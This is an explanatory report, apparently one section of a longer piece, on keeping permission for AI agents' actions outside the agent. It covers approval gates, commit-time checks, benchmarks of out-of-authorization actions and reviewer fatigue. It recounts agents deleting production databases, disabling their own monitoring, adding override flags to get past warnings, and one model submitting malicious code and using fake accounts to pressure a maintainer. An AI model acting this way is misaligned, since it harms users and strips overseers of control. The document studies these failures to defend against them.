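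The 1996 rules allow one officer at a time to sleep, but both must be awake if the authenticator safe is unlocked, the blast door is open or a seal on the equipment may be broken. Both must also be awake if anyone else is in the launch centre, with a few exceptions for senior commanders. These rules are probably easier to obey than a requirement that the officers watch each other constantly, because both have to be alert only when one of them, or a visitor, would have a better chance to do harm.

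## How can permission be kept outside an AI agent?

The language model in an AI agent uses software tools by writing requests, such as a command to run or a file to open. An ordinary program around the model carries out each request and returns the result as text, and the model then writes its next request. Because the model produces only text, it can't change anything unless the program acts on that text, so the program is the natural place for a permission gate.

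Suppose an online shop keeps its customers' addresses in a column of its customer table and wants to move them to a separate table. An engineer asks an agent to write the migration, a script that changes the structure of a database. The script copies the addresses into the new table and then deletes the old column. The agent has tested it on a copy of the database but still has to run it on the production database behind the shop's website. If the script has a mistake, the shop may lose addresses and have to restore a backup.

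### An instruction to ask first

The engineer could write "ask before you touch production" in the agent's instructions. If the agent also has the production password, no lock enforces that rule, as was the case for Minuteman crews before 1977. The agent may obey nearly every time, but nothing stops it from running a migration when it doesn't. *Authorization you build*, a set of UT Austin lecture slides, describes an agent that erased a live database in July 2025 because it still had working credentials during a code freeze that was stated only in words.

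Better training would make such failures rarer, but Bhattarai and Vu (2026) argue in *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* that it can't turn the instruction into a gate. A model receives its operator's instructions, the user's request and any documents it reads as a single stream of text. The markers that show who wrote which part are in the same stream, so an attacker who plants text in a document can imitate them. The model's learned ability to tell commands from data relies on the content of the text, which the attacker can also choose. Bhattarai and Vu conclude that the model has a nonzero probability of treating some planted text as a command.

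Their argument is only a sketch of a proof and doesn't show how large that probability is. It could be tiny for a well-trained model. But they also make a simpler point that doesn't involve an attacker. A model can't work out from the wording of a request whether the shop has approved today's migration, however well it behaves, because that is a fact about the shop.

### Permission modes in coding agents

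According to UT Austin's *Permissions and sandboxing*, every permission system has to settle what an agent can touch and when it must ask. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes a separate control for each in its coding agent, Codex. A sandbox, enforced by the operating system, limits which files and networks the agent can reach, and an approval policy sets when the agent must stop and ask.

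By default, Codex on an engineer's computer can edit files in the project folder but has no network access. It could therefore write the migration without asking, but it would need approval to connect to a production database on another machine. A full-access setting removes both the sandbox and the approvals. OpenAI doesn't recommend it, and the settings it has published for its own use of Codex leave it out.

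Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* lists six permission modes for Claude Code, the company's coding agent. The last column of the table shows what would happen to the shop's migration command if the agent had the production password and nobody had written a special rule for the command.

| Mode | What runs without asking the user | The migration command |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | Reading files | Waits for the user |
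| Accept edits | Reading and editing files, common file commands | Waits for the user |
| Plan | Reading, and commands that a second model approves | Needs approval from the second model or the user |
| Auto | Nearly everything, after a second model's review | Runs if the second model allows it |
| Don't ask | Tools that someone approved beforehand | Runs only if it is on the list |
| Bypass permissions | Nearly everything | Runs |

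Manual mode is an action gate, at least for consequential commands, and bypass is a mode gate. Auto mode also gates each action, but a second language model grants permission instead of a person. By late November 2026, auto mode was the built-in default for interactive sessions, although Anthropic warns that it "does not guarantee safety" and shouldn't replace review of sensitive operations.

Some prompts combine two permissions in one answer. When Claude Code presents a plan, the first option usually both approves the plan and switches the session to auto mode. An engineer who chooses it only to approve a migration plan may also stop being asked about each step. The Patriot director's order to bring launchers to ready likewise permitted more than he intended. Claude Code also offers a separate option to approve the plan and keep reviewing edits by hand.

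Users can also choose "don't ask again" for a kind of command, and Claude Code then reuses that approval in future sessions in the same project instead of asking again. An approval that made sense for a test database may still apply when the same command runs on the production database.

The program, not the model, enforces these modes and rules, so telling the model to change them has no effect. A rule that denies an action holds in every mode, even bypass. But a rule that denies a shell command matches the command's text, and a different command can often start the same program. Anthropic says that such rules aren't a security boundary around a program. If the shop denied its usual migration command, the agent might still be able to send the same instructions to the database through a different program.

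Withholding the password would stop both attempts. Codex does something like this when it runs on OpenAI's servers. Passwords and other secrets are available while the environment is being set up, and the system removes them before the agent starts work.

The agent must also be unable to change its own permissions. Permission rules are often stored in files, so a coding agent that can edit files may be able to change them. Codex's default sandbox keeps its settings folder in the project read-only. Claude Code's bypass mode lets the agent write to the equivalent folder without a permission prompt, which is one reason to use that mode only on an isolated machine.

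### Propose, decide, execute

If the agent doesn't have the production password, some other program has to run the migration. In Bhattarai and Vu's design, the model proposes an action in a fixed format, a program outside the model decides whether to allow it, and a trusted adapter turns an allowed proposal into a real call to the tool.

The shop could give its agent a short list of actions, such as reading the database's structure, running the tests and running a named migration file on a named database, but none for sending arbitrary instructions to the database. If the agent proposed running `move_addresses.sql` on production, the deciding program would look up whose agent it is, what the shop's policy allows and whether someone has approved the migration, and only the adapter would have the database password.

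Bhattarai and Vu write the decision as a function σ(action, parameters, context), which always returns either "allow" or "deny". The same inputs always give the same answer, and no language model takes part. The agent can't change the answer by writing a persuasive case that the migration is urgent, because σ doesn't take that text as an input.

The paper's theorem states that if σ is correctly implemented and every action must pass through it, no sequence of model outputs can cause an action that is missing from the list or that σ denies. The paper gives no proof, but the result follows almost directly from the definitions, because a denied action cannot run if the deciding program is the only route to the tools and runs nothing it has denied. It is harder to ensure that σ is correctly implemented and that every action passes through it.

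The theorem applies only if every action the agent takes is checked at the gate, a condition Saltzer and Schroeder called complete mediation. If the shop has an old administration page that still accepts the agent's login, the agent can go around the gate. The policy also has to be right. If it allows any migration that has passed its tests, the gate will run one that passes the tests and deletes the wrong column. Bhattarai and Vu claim to prevent only unauthorized actions, and give the example of a user with permission to send email who sends something harmful as a case their claim doesn't cover.

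A fixed list of actions could remove much of what makes an agent useful. Bhattarai and Vu respond that the people deploying the agent can list any legitimate action except unlimited free-form execution. That exception limits coding agents, which do most of their work by writing commands that nobody anticipated. But if the list includes "run any command", the deciding program must again rely on matching text to judge arbitrary code. A reasonable compromise is to let the agent act freely inside a sandbox and use the list only for actions that reach outside it.

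The objection they take most seriously is that nobody can write a program that determines whether an arbitrary action is safe. They reply that the gate only has to enforce a policy that people have specified. That seems right, but whoever writes the policy still has to work out which actions are safe, and no fixed rule can determine whether the shop wants this particular migration today.

A person has to approve some actions, but not all of them. UT Austin sorts actions by their consequences and by how easily someone can reverse them. The agent can read files and run tests automatically. A draft that colleagues can see triggers a notification. Sending email or deploying software requires a person to approve the exact action. Deleting data requires two people or a closely logged emergency procedure. The address migration deletes a column, so it would be in the last group unless the shop could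 easily restore the data.

### What did the manager approve?

Suppose the shop's manager gets a message that reads "Approve database migration?" and clicks yes. The agent can't proceed until the manager clicks, but it isn't clear what the manager has agreed to. The agent might change the migration script afterwards or run it on a second database, and the recorded approval would look the same.

Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026), in *Approve What, Exactly?*, propose a two-part test. An approval protects an action only if someone who took over the agent couldn't produce the approval, and the approval is tied to the exact action that runs. A "yes" typed into a chat that the agent can write to fails the first part. A one-time code sent to a manager's phone may pass the first part, but it fails the second if it would work for any action.

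Banks have already faced the second problem. European payment rules require the code a customer enters to be linked to the amount and the payee, both of which the customer must see. If either changes, the code becomes invalid. Approval binding likewise ensures that an agent's action runs only if it is exactly what someone approved and the approval is still valid.

The lecture slides from UT Austin show one way to keep permission outside the agent. The agent first prepares a complete description of the action without carrying it out. A program computes a digest of the description, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters a single character. The manager approves that digest. The resulting grant expires after 15 minutes and contains a random number that the system accepts only once.

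For the shop, the grant might allow the file with this fingerprint to run once on the production database before 14:15, if the database is still at version 41 and last night's backup has finished. If the agent corrects a line of the script at 14:05, the fingerprint no longer matches and the gate blocks the run. If the migration fails halfway, the agent can't retry it with the same grant. This is inconvenient, but the manager should probably look again after a half-finished migration.

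If the manager doesn't answer, the migration doesn't run. UT Austin warns against treating an approver's absence as approval, and recommends that a refused agent describe what has changed and propose a new request. After a successful run, the adapter should record which grant it used and what changed in the database, because the agent's report isn't evidence of either.

If the agent writes the text that the manager reads, the manager approves a description rather than an action. An agent could fairly describe a script that deletes a column as "tidy up address storage". In a design by Kodathala and colleagues, trusted software writes the approval request from the action itself, and the agent's explanation appears in a box marked as untrusted. This made a large difference in their tests, in which language models stood in for the approver. Moving the approval from a trusted display on the agent's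 own computer to a separate phone had no measurable benefit, though a phone should help if an attacker controls that computer.

Binding fixes which action the manager has approved, but it doesn't ensure that the manager understands that action. For example, a manager can approve a specific 200-line script without reading it or knowing what it does.

Existing products often lack binding. Kodathala and colleagues audited ten systems for running agents and could measure binding in eight. In four of those, something could change the action between approval and execution. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) collects 17 published security advisories about approval flaws that the makers of three agent products had fixed. In 12, the product did something the approval didn't cover, even though nothing had changed since the approval. In the other five, the approval outlived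 a change in the facts it depended on, such as a new version of an approved script. The advisories show that such failures happen in real products but not how often, because Santos-Grueiro was looking for flaws of this kind and 13 of the 17 concern a single product.

### Checking at the moment of effect

An approval can be correct when it is given and wrong a few minutes later. Suppose the manager approves the migration at 14:00. At 14:05 a colleague changes the old address column so that it also stores delivery instructions, which moves the database to version 42. The agent's script hasn't changed and the grant is valid for another ten minutes, but the script would now delete the delivery instructions without copying them first.

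Or suppose the manager withdraws the approval at 14:05 because a sale has just started. The script and the database are unchanged, so a program that checks only those will still allow the migration.

Santos-Grueiro proposes commit-time authorization, which puts the decisive check at the last point where the system can still stop an action from taking effect. The table shows how the proposal's five conditions apply to the migration.

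| Condition | What must be true when the migration takes effect |
|---|---|
| Grant | The manager's approval is live, and nobody has withdrawn or used it |
| Premises | The database is still at version 41 |
| Dependencies | The backup has finished |
| Binding | The script and the target database are the ones in the approval |
| Eligibility | Nobody has cancelled or replaced the task that the agent is working on |

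All five conditions must hold for the same approval. Suppose the manager approved the migration for version 41, then approved it again when the database moved to version 42. The manager later withdrew the second approval, but nobody remembered to withdraw the first. A program that checked each condition separately would find that the first approval was live and that the second matched the current version, so it would run the migration even though no live approval covered version 42.

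The program also has to check the approval and make the change in a single indivisible operation. If it checks the approval and starts the migration a second later, the manager may withdraw the approval in between. Database software can usually prevent this by locking the relevant records during the check and the change. If the database applies the whole migration script as one transaction, nothing is permanent until the end, so the final check belongs there. If it makes each change permanent as it goes, the shop would have to check the approval before each one or accept that a withdrawal may come too late.

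Locking is harder when one service stores the approvals and another runs the database. In that case, the approval service can check the manager's grant and issue a single-use reservation that expires quickly and covers only this migration. The database marks the reservation as used in the same operation that makes the change. However, withdrawing the grant has no effect on a reservation already issued.

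Short reservations limit this problem, but legitimate actions fail if the reservations are too short. In Santos-Grueiro's tests on cloud servers, about 96% of actions on separate targets finished when reservations lasted 0.1 seconds, and more than 99% finished when reservations lasted 0.3 seconds. The manager's approval can therefore last for minutes, while the period in which nobody can withdraw it lasts less than a second.

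Santos-Grueiro used the proof-checking language Lean to prove that every action such a gate commits has at least one complete and valid justification at that moment. The proof assumes that every protected action passes through the gate, that the check and the effect are indivisible, and that the policy lists every fact that matters. If the shop's colleague had started storing delivery instructions in the old column without changing the database's version number, the check would have passed and the instructions would have been lost, unless the policy also listed the website's current release as a premise.

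### Can the agent check for itself?

Relying on the agent to notice when its approval no longer holds would be simpler than using a gate. Santos-Grueiro tested this on 18 tasks with five models, though not the strongest current ones. The instructions permitted a change only while the approval and its conditions held. Partway through a task, the experimenter withdrew the approval or changed a fact it depended on. The table shows how often each agent then completed the task with an unauthorized change when no gate stopped it.

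| Model | Not told | Could look up the status | Told of the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 26 of 36 | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 32 of 36 | 10 of 36 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 2 of 36 | 1 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 17 of 27 | 0 of 23 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 22 of 36 | 0 of 36 |

(Fable's totals are lower because its provider's safety filter refused some of the requests.)

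The first column is a little unfair to the agents, because they had no way to discover some of the changes in approval. But their tools could have revealed 14 of the 36, and in those cases the four models without refusals still made 8 to 13 unauthorized changes each. The three strongest models almost always stopped when someone told them about the change. Most didn't check for themselves, but GPT-5.6 Sol checked the status after the change in 34 of 36 runs. Checking is still not enough, because an approval can end after the agent's last check.

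A gate that checks approval at the moment an action takes effect doesn't rely on the agent to check. In a separate test, the same three models fixed software bugs and published the result, but someone withdrew their approval to publish without telling them. Without the gate, they published in all 12 runs. With it, they didn't publish to the forbidden destination in any of 12 runs. In 11 of those, the agent then published to a test site it had separate approval to use, as its instructions allowed, and in the other it stopped.

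### When the answer doesn't reach the action

Even an exact and current decision is useless if the software that acts doesn't follow it. In *Auditable Authorization for LLM Agents*, Deng, Lu and colleagues (2026) replayed 59 publicly shared automated workflows that ask a person to approve or reject a step. In four of them, the step ran after the person chose "reject". Three of the four never checked the answer. The fourth followed the branch for rejected requests and then marked the request as approved.

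The opposite failure also happened in tests of CrewAI, a framework for building agents. The approvals were on record and the data was intact, but 336 of 672 approved actions never ran because the software didn't put the approved step back in its queue after a pause. A repair by Deng and colleagues made all 672 run.

Another test used a bank transfer that was approved on condition that a minimum balance remained. Another payment then reduced the balance, but the transfer still went through in all four trials with each of three models. Like an instruction to ask first, a condition that exists only in the conversation does not block the action.

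Strict checks can cause unwanted refusals. Santos-Grueiro found that agents sometimes submitted two approved changes to the same record together. The first changed the record's version number, so the gate refused the second. The same would happen with two migrations that the shop's manager approved together. Binding an approval to fewer facts reduces such refusals but makes the gate more likely to miss a change that matters. This is the always/never dilemma again, though a wrongly refused migration usually just requires another request to the manager.

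### Permitted steps, forbidden result

These checks each apply to a single action, but a series of permitted actions can add up to something the user has forbidden. Suppose the shop doesn't allow customer data to leave the company. Some addresses cause errors when the agent tests its migration, so it copies those rows from the live database into a test file, which it has permission to do. It later packs its test files into `migration-tests.zip`. Then it asks to send the archive to the outside contractor who maintains the database, and who is on the list of approved recipients.

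*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a cumulative authorization failure. In its example, an agent is allowed to send an auditor only the totals from a set of invoices. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the full invoice rows into a report, then ask to send the report to the auditor. The tool, the recipient and the file name are all acceptable, but the file's contents came from rows the agent was not allowed to send.

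Binding doesn't help here, because the approved action is exactly the one that runs. Hossain and colleagues propose showing approvers the consequence of an action as well as the call. Trusted software records where each file's contents came from, without relying on the agent's account. The approver sees the user's original restriction, the exact action and a sentence connecting that action to the earlier steps. For the shop, the sentence might be "This archive contains rows from the live customer table, and sending it would give them to an outside contractor." The approver can also open the records behind the sentence.

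In a test of the idea, 80 volunteers each used one of four interfaces and made 960 decisions in total about an agent's requests. Half of the requests were unsafe.

| What the approver saw | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Exact action, user's restriction and full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
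| The same facts, organized around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The effect of organizing it around the consequence is uncertain. After statistical adjustment, that interface reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points compared with the full log, but the 95% interval ran from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8, and only 20 people used each interface. When a violation depended on a link across several steps, people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with each of the two interfaces.

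Even with the best interface, people approved about a quarter of the unsafe requests, although half of the trials included one. The shop's manager might see one unsafe request in a thousand, and would probably be less alert.

The software that tracks where data came from can also block actions without a person deciding. In a separate test with two small models, Hossain and colleagues had it block any action that it classified as forbidden or couldn't assess. Unauthorized effects fell from 52 to 6 in 120 runs with one model and from 58 to 7 with the other. Each model completed four fewer legitimate tasks out of 120. When the software could monitor only some of the agent's activity, it caught 64% of cumulative violations instead of 86%, and blocking whatever it couldn't assess reduced the completion of legitimate tasks to about 77%.

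Bhattarai and Vu propose a similar gate based on labels. Rows from the customer table would carry the label "confidential", and every file made from them would inherit it. The adapter that sends files would refuse to send a confidential one unless someone had explicitly released it and the system had recorded the release. The agent's archive would then stay inside the shop even if the manager had clicked yes.

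A person is more useful in cases that such software can't resolve. Hossain and colleagues suggest sending those cases to the approver along with a note of what information is missing. If the shop's records didn't show where one file in the archive came from, the manager would learn that before deciding whether to send it.

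## How often do AI agents act beyond what they were authorized to do?

A gate outside the agent takes work to build and sometimes blocks legitimate actions, so it would hardly be worth building if agents reliably followed their instructions. An out-of-authorization action goes beyond what the user or operator permitted, whether or not it does damage. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a woman who asks her agent which emails she could archive or delete. The agent gives her a list, but it has already archived several threads and deleted a handful of promotional emails. Those actions were out of authorization because she had asked only for suggestions, even though she lost nothing she wanted.

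### A benchmark of authorization

To measure how often agents exceed their authorization, Zhang and colleagues collected 44 documented cases of this from online forums, news reports, policy documents and research papers. They turned each case into a contract that specifies the user's instruction, what counts as finishing the task, and the action that would go beyond the instruction. In one case, the user asks the agent to find out why some code won't compile and to consult a forum. The agent isn't authorized to post on the forum from the user's account.

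They expanded the 44 cases into 286 tasks, mostly by changing one feature of an existing task, such as the setting, the stakes or the pressure on the agent to overstep. The pressure might be a vague instruction, an expired permission still in the agent's memory, or a forbidden shortcut that takes fewer steps than the permitted route. In 118 tasks, the pressure is malicious. For example, a planted document might order the forbidden action or forge an approval.

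The agents worked in a simulated environment where nothing blocked the forbidden action and they could always finish the task without it. Another language model played the user. It answered the agent's questions and refused anything outside the contract, but it never gave a warning unprompted. The benchmark therefore measures what agents do when the user's instruction is the only restraint.

Zhang and colleagues tested four models, each at low and high reasoning effort (roughly, how much the model works through before it acts) and in three harnesses, the programs that connect a model to its tools. This gave 24 configurations and 6,864 runs. For each run, another model judged separately whether the agent finished the task and whether it overstepped. A person labelled 100 of the runs without seeing those judgments and agreed with the model about overstepping in 97.

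### One run in five

The agents acted beyond their authorization in 19.2% of runs. Rates for individual configurations ranged from 10.5% to 26.6%, but the models differed less when their rates were averaged over harnesses and effort levels.

| Model | Finished the task | Overstepped | At low effort | At high effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 95.7% | 15.4% | 17.0% | 13.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 95.1% | 17.9% | 16.2% | 19.6% |
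| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 83.1% | 19.6% | 19.7% | 19.6% |
| GLM 5.3 | 94.8% | 23.7% | 24.1% | 23.2% |
| All | 92.2% | 19.2% | 19.3% | 19.1% |

More reasoning made no significant difference overall to how often the models overstepped (p = 0.77). But at high effort, GPT-5.6 Sol overstepped less and Claude Sonnet 5 overstepped more. Both changes were statistically significant, so the effect of extra reasoning may depend on the model, and a designer can't assume that it helps.

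Agents overstepped their authorization in 19.1% of the runs in which they finished the task, almost the same as the overall rate, so finishing the task was not a sign that an agent had stayed within it.

Zhang and colleagues also ran 30 of the tasks three times in every configuration. In 24.3% of the 720 combinations of task and configuration, the agent overstepped at least once. If each run had an independent 19% chance of overstepping, that figure would be about 47%. The same agent therefore seems to overstep repeatedly on the same tasks. This suggests that asking it to check its own work with a second run would add little, because the same cause would affect both runs.

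The 19.2% rate applies to tasks like those Zhang and colleagues tested, which they based on known failures and designed to put agents under pressure. Their claim that a user who delegates five tasks can expect an agent to overstep in one therefore doesn't extend to everyday use. However, the judge checked only for the actions named in each contract, so it would have missed any other overstepping. The runs also lasted about five minutes, and an agent that works for a day has many more chances to go wrong.

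A second benchmark, from *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (Cao, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), has 648 tasks that each offer a tempting but unauthorized shortcut. The more capable models overstepped in 43% to 61% of runs. Cao and colleagues kept only tasks where agents had overstepped in at least two of eight trial runs, so the high rates partly reflect how the tasks were chosen. They call the benchmark a stress test and say it doesn't measure how common the problem is in ordinary use.

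The boundaries also rest partly on unwritten professional norms. In one example, an agent asked to draft a follow-up email searches a manager's mailbox for useful details, although the contact record it already has is enough. Collecting too much data was the most common kind of overstepping. Overstepping was usually avoidable, since at least one run finished the task without it in 86% of the tasks analysed. The model with the lowest rate of overstepping, 2.9%, finished only 27% of its tasks, so it may have stayed within bounds mainly because it did very little.

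Agents can also overstep explicit limits. *Beyond Automation* (2026) examines how people use language models in penetration testing, which means trying to break into a network with its owner's permission. In two cases, the model tested networks outside the limits that the participant had set. In another, the model suggested an out-of-scope network, treated the participant's selection of it as authorization, and continued even after recognizing that the network was outside the original scope. OpenAI's agents have similarly taken routine coding instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026).

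### Does an agent hold back when an action is dangerous?

One way to avoid constant approval requests is to let an agent act freely and rely on it to stop when a step looks dangerous. Zhang and colleagues tested something close to this with 91 pairs of tasks. Both tasks in a pair had the same setting, kind of pressure and forbidden action, but the action did direct harm in only one of them, for example by leaking private information, losing money or destroying important files.

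Agents overstepped in 17.9% of runs when the action did direct harm and in 20.8% when it did not, a difference that was not significant (p = 0.12). Because 24 runs of the same scenario are not independent, a test that treats them as independent overstates the evidence (p = 0.002). Of the four models, only Gemini 3.8 Flash overstepped clearly less often when the action did direct harm (17.9% against 24.4%).

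Agents may be slightly more careful when an action could cause harm, and the experiment may have been too small to show it. But even if the whole difference is real, the prospect of harm prevented only about one in seven of the oversteps that would otherwise have happened, which is far too few for it to replace a gate. The harms were also fairly ordinary, and models may react more strongly to something like a request for help with a weapon.

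An agent that could judge danger perfectly would still not know what it was authorized to do. A user may have told it to delete a production table, which is dangerous, but not to archive an email, which is harmless. In the benchmark, 36.6% of all overstepping occurred in tasks where it did no direct harm, and a monitor that checked only for harm would have missed it.

In 87 other pairs, agents overstepped less often under malicious pressure (17.6% of runs) than under ordinary pressure (23.5%), a significant difference. Developers have put a lot of work into teaching models to distrust planted commands, which may be why agents now overstep more often when a procedure is inconvenient than when an attacker pressures them.

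Agents that asked the user something before finishing overstepped in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for the rest. Asking may help, but agents may also ask more often when the boundary is easier to see, and the simulated user always answered promptly and correctly. In 214 of the 313 runs where the agent both overstepped and contacted the user, it first contacted the user after overstepping.

### A token for domain names

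PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to manage bookings. On 24 April 2026, its coding agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was working in the company's staging environment, which is meant for testing. The agent ran into a problem with a credential and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume that held the production database at Railway, the company that hosts PocketOS's data.

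The agent needed an access token to do this, and it found one on the user's machine. PocketOS's founder, Crane, says in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the token, which he had created to add and remove custom domain names, was in a file unrelated to the task. Abdelwahab, writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, also says the agent found the token stored locally.

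So the agent in effect had authority that nobody had meant to give it. The token was long-lived and gave access to everything in the account, not just the management of domain names. The agent could also act without anyone's permission, because a deletion through Railway's programming interface took effect at once, with no confirmation. Railway's dashboard, by contrast, let users undo a deletion for 48 hours.

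The only restraint was written rules. Crane says both Cursor's instructions and his project's rules prohibited the agent from running destructive commands unless someone asked. He published the agent's later "confession", in which it listed the rules it had broken and wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. The confession is weak evidence of what went wrong, since a model can write a plausible explanation of its earlier output without a record of the cause.

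Crane and Abdelwahab disagree about whether a safer token was available. Crane wrote that every Railway token was effectively all-powerful. Abdelwahab lists tokens limited to one workspace or one project, but concedes that Railway didn't make it obvious which to choose. The limits he describes are mostly on where a token works, while Crane also wanted limits on what it can do. A token limited to PocketOS's production project might still have let the agent delete the production database.

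The deletion also made the ordinary backups unavailable, so PocketOS at first had to restore a three-month-old copy. When customers arrived to collect cars on Saturday morning, the rental companies had no record of them. Railway later recovered all the data and extended the 48-hour undo period to deletions made through its programming interface, though an agent can still delete a database without asking.

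### A production database in the wrong field

Three months later, a developer deliberately gave Claude Opus 5 direct access to the live database of a personal website and let it run commands and repair the database's structure by itself. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676* (2026) dates the case to 28 July and relies on the developer's own report. The fullest account, Antipov's (2026) *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*, is in Russian.

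The agent ran `prisma migrate diff`, a command from a widely used database tool. The command can use a "shadow" database, a disposable copy that the tool wipes and rebuilds from the project's past migrations. The agent gave it the address of the production database instead. The tool reset all 22 tables, including users, reviews and almost 130 entries about the software listed on the site. Two tables disappeared because the old migrations did not include them. The agent then told the developer that it had destroyed the database and was to blame. The developer later recovered or rebuilt most of the content.

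The developer had knowingly given the agent a key for work on that database. The key allowed the agent to do anything from reading a table to erasing all of them without further permission. This was closer to an accident than the PocketOS deletion, because the agent was using access meant for the task and apparently mistook one database for another. A read-only credential would have prevented the mistake, but also the repairs the developer wanted. An action gate before any change to production could have allowed the repairs, but the person approving this command would have needed to know that a "diff" command can erase a database.

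Madden (2026), in *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database*, blames such deletions on database tools more than on agents. Madden writes for Prisma, which makes one of these tools and was promoting a new version without a shadow database, but he is frank that the old version wiped the shadow database on every run without asking. He also describes an agent whose response to a warning about a database's structure led to the loss of 87 tables. When warnings block an automated command, the tool's error message often names the option that overrides them, so the agent can add that option and run the command anyway.

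### An attack on a real project

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organization, gave several models a hacking exercise in which they had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately left internet access on and some safety filters off. AISI's *Incident Report* reports that in 10 of 122 runs, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people and organizations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that nine of these were among the 43 runs of one model, Claude Mythos 5.

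In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer into accepting it. AISI's staff, who had the authority to grant internet access, had granted it for the whole exercise without limiting whom an agent could contact, so the agent needed no further permission to approach the maintainer. But the maintainer had separate authority to accept or reject the code, and the agent tried to obtain that approval by deception. According to AISI (2026), the attack caused no real-world harm.

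AISI then replayed the scenario in simulation. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that the model often reasoned that its targets were part of the exercise, and gave invalid justifications for thinking so. This belief does not fully explain the attacks, because the model frequently attacked even in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. The problem was most prominent in Mythos 5, but models from other companies gave similar results.

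The conditions were unusual, because the model had been told to hack something and its usual safeguards were off. Still, this is a more serious version of what the paired tasks showed, which is that a model can correctly describe a danger when asked and still go ahead.

### What incident reports leave out

These incidents show what can happen when an agent needs nobody's permission, but they provide very little evidence of how often it happens. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that a scan of about 481 million transcripts found four incidents in which the company's models had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems. Dividing four by 481 million would give a misleadingly low rate, because most of those transcripts probably gave the model no way to reach a real system. An earlier search covered only the roughly 141,000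 transcripts in which the company thought a model could have had internet access. It found three of the incidents but missed the fourth, which was in a set of transcripts the company had overlooked.

A search for breaches also can't show how often gates prevented them. Suppose agents at a thousand companies tried to delete a production database, and restricted tokens stopped all but one of them. The public would hear about one deletion, just as it would if only one agent had ever tried and no gate had stopped anything. To distinguish these cases, someone would have to count the refused requests and work out how many should have been refused. Those requests are in companies' private logs, and companies have little reason to publicize deletions they prevented.

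## Do people who approve an agent's actions catch the dangerous ones?

In Anthropic's own logs, Claude Code users were accepting 93% of permission requests when the company introduced auto mode in March 2026 (*How we built Claude Code auto mode*) and 97% by August (*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026). Anthropic thinks many of them click through by reflex. This is approval fatigue, the loss of attention that comes from answering many requests.

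The approval rate alone is poor evidence of fatigue, because most requests are safe. If one command in 100 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer approves 99% of commands. A reviewer who reads nothing and rejects three commands in 100 at random approves 97%, including nearly all the dangerous ones. Nobody can judge either reviewer without knowing which commands were dangerous.

Users' settings are better evidence that they find the prompts tiresome. By June 2026, 62% of users had at some point turned off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports about agents and files and finds that weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had let actions run without a prompt, and in 31, the prompt showed a command but not its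 effect on the files. For example, approving `python3 setup.py` permits whatever code the script contains.

*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than preference. If so, a product that turns repeated approvals into a standing permission may give the agent authority that users never really decided to grant.

### One dangerous command per session

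To measure what reviewers miss, Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. They worked in a test environment, not on their own projects. They knew that someone was evaluating them, but not which behaviour mattered. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. (The dangerous command never ran.)

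The testers caught 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic reports that auto mode blocked 800 commands that testers approved and allowed six that testers rejected. The other two numbers in the table follow by subtraction.

| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

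Requiring approval from both the tester and auto mode's classifier would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the classifier alone. Testers would have caught about 16 of the 116 commands the classifier missed, rather than six, if their catches had been unrelated to the classifier's. This suggests that the commands the classifier missed were also harder for people to spot.

Testers rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. That fits Hawley's view of Patriot operators, that people are bad at watching a machine that nearly always works. Claude Code's users reject 3% of ordinary prompts, so testers late in a session may hardly have been distinguishing dangerous commands from routine ones. (This is a rough comparison, since the two groups were doing different work.)

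However, each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the decline comes from comparing different testers. Those who had answered 50 prompts may have included more people who click quickly. Anthropic also doesn't report how the vendor chose when to make the swap. Fatigue might explain only part of the decline.

Real users might also do better than 13.6%, because their own files are at risk. But a real dangerous command may look more ordinary than the ones in the test. Anthropic makes the product that did better, and it didn't report how many harmless commands the testers and the classifier blocked. These are reasons to distrust the exact figures, but their effect would have to be very large to reverse a gap of 75 percentage points.

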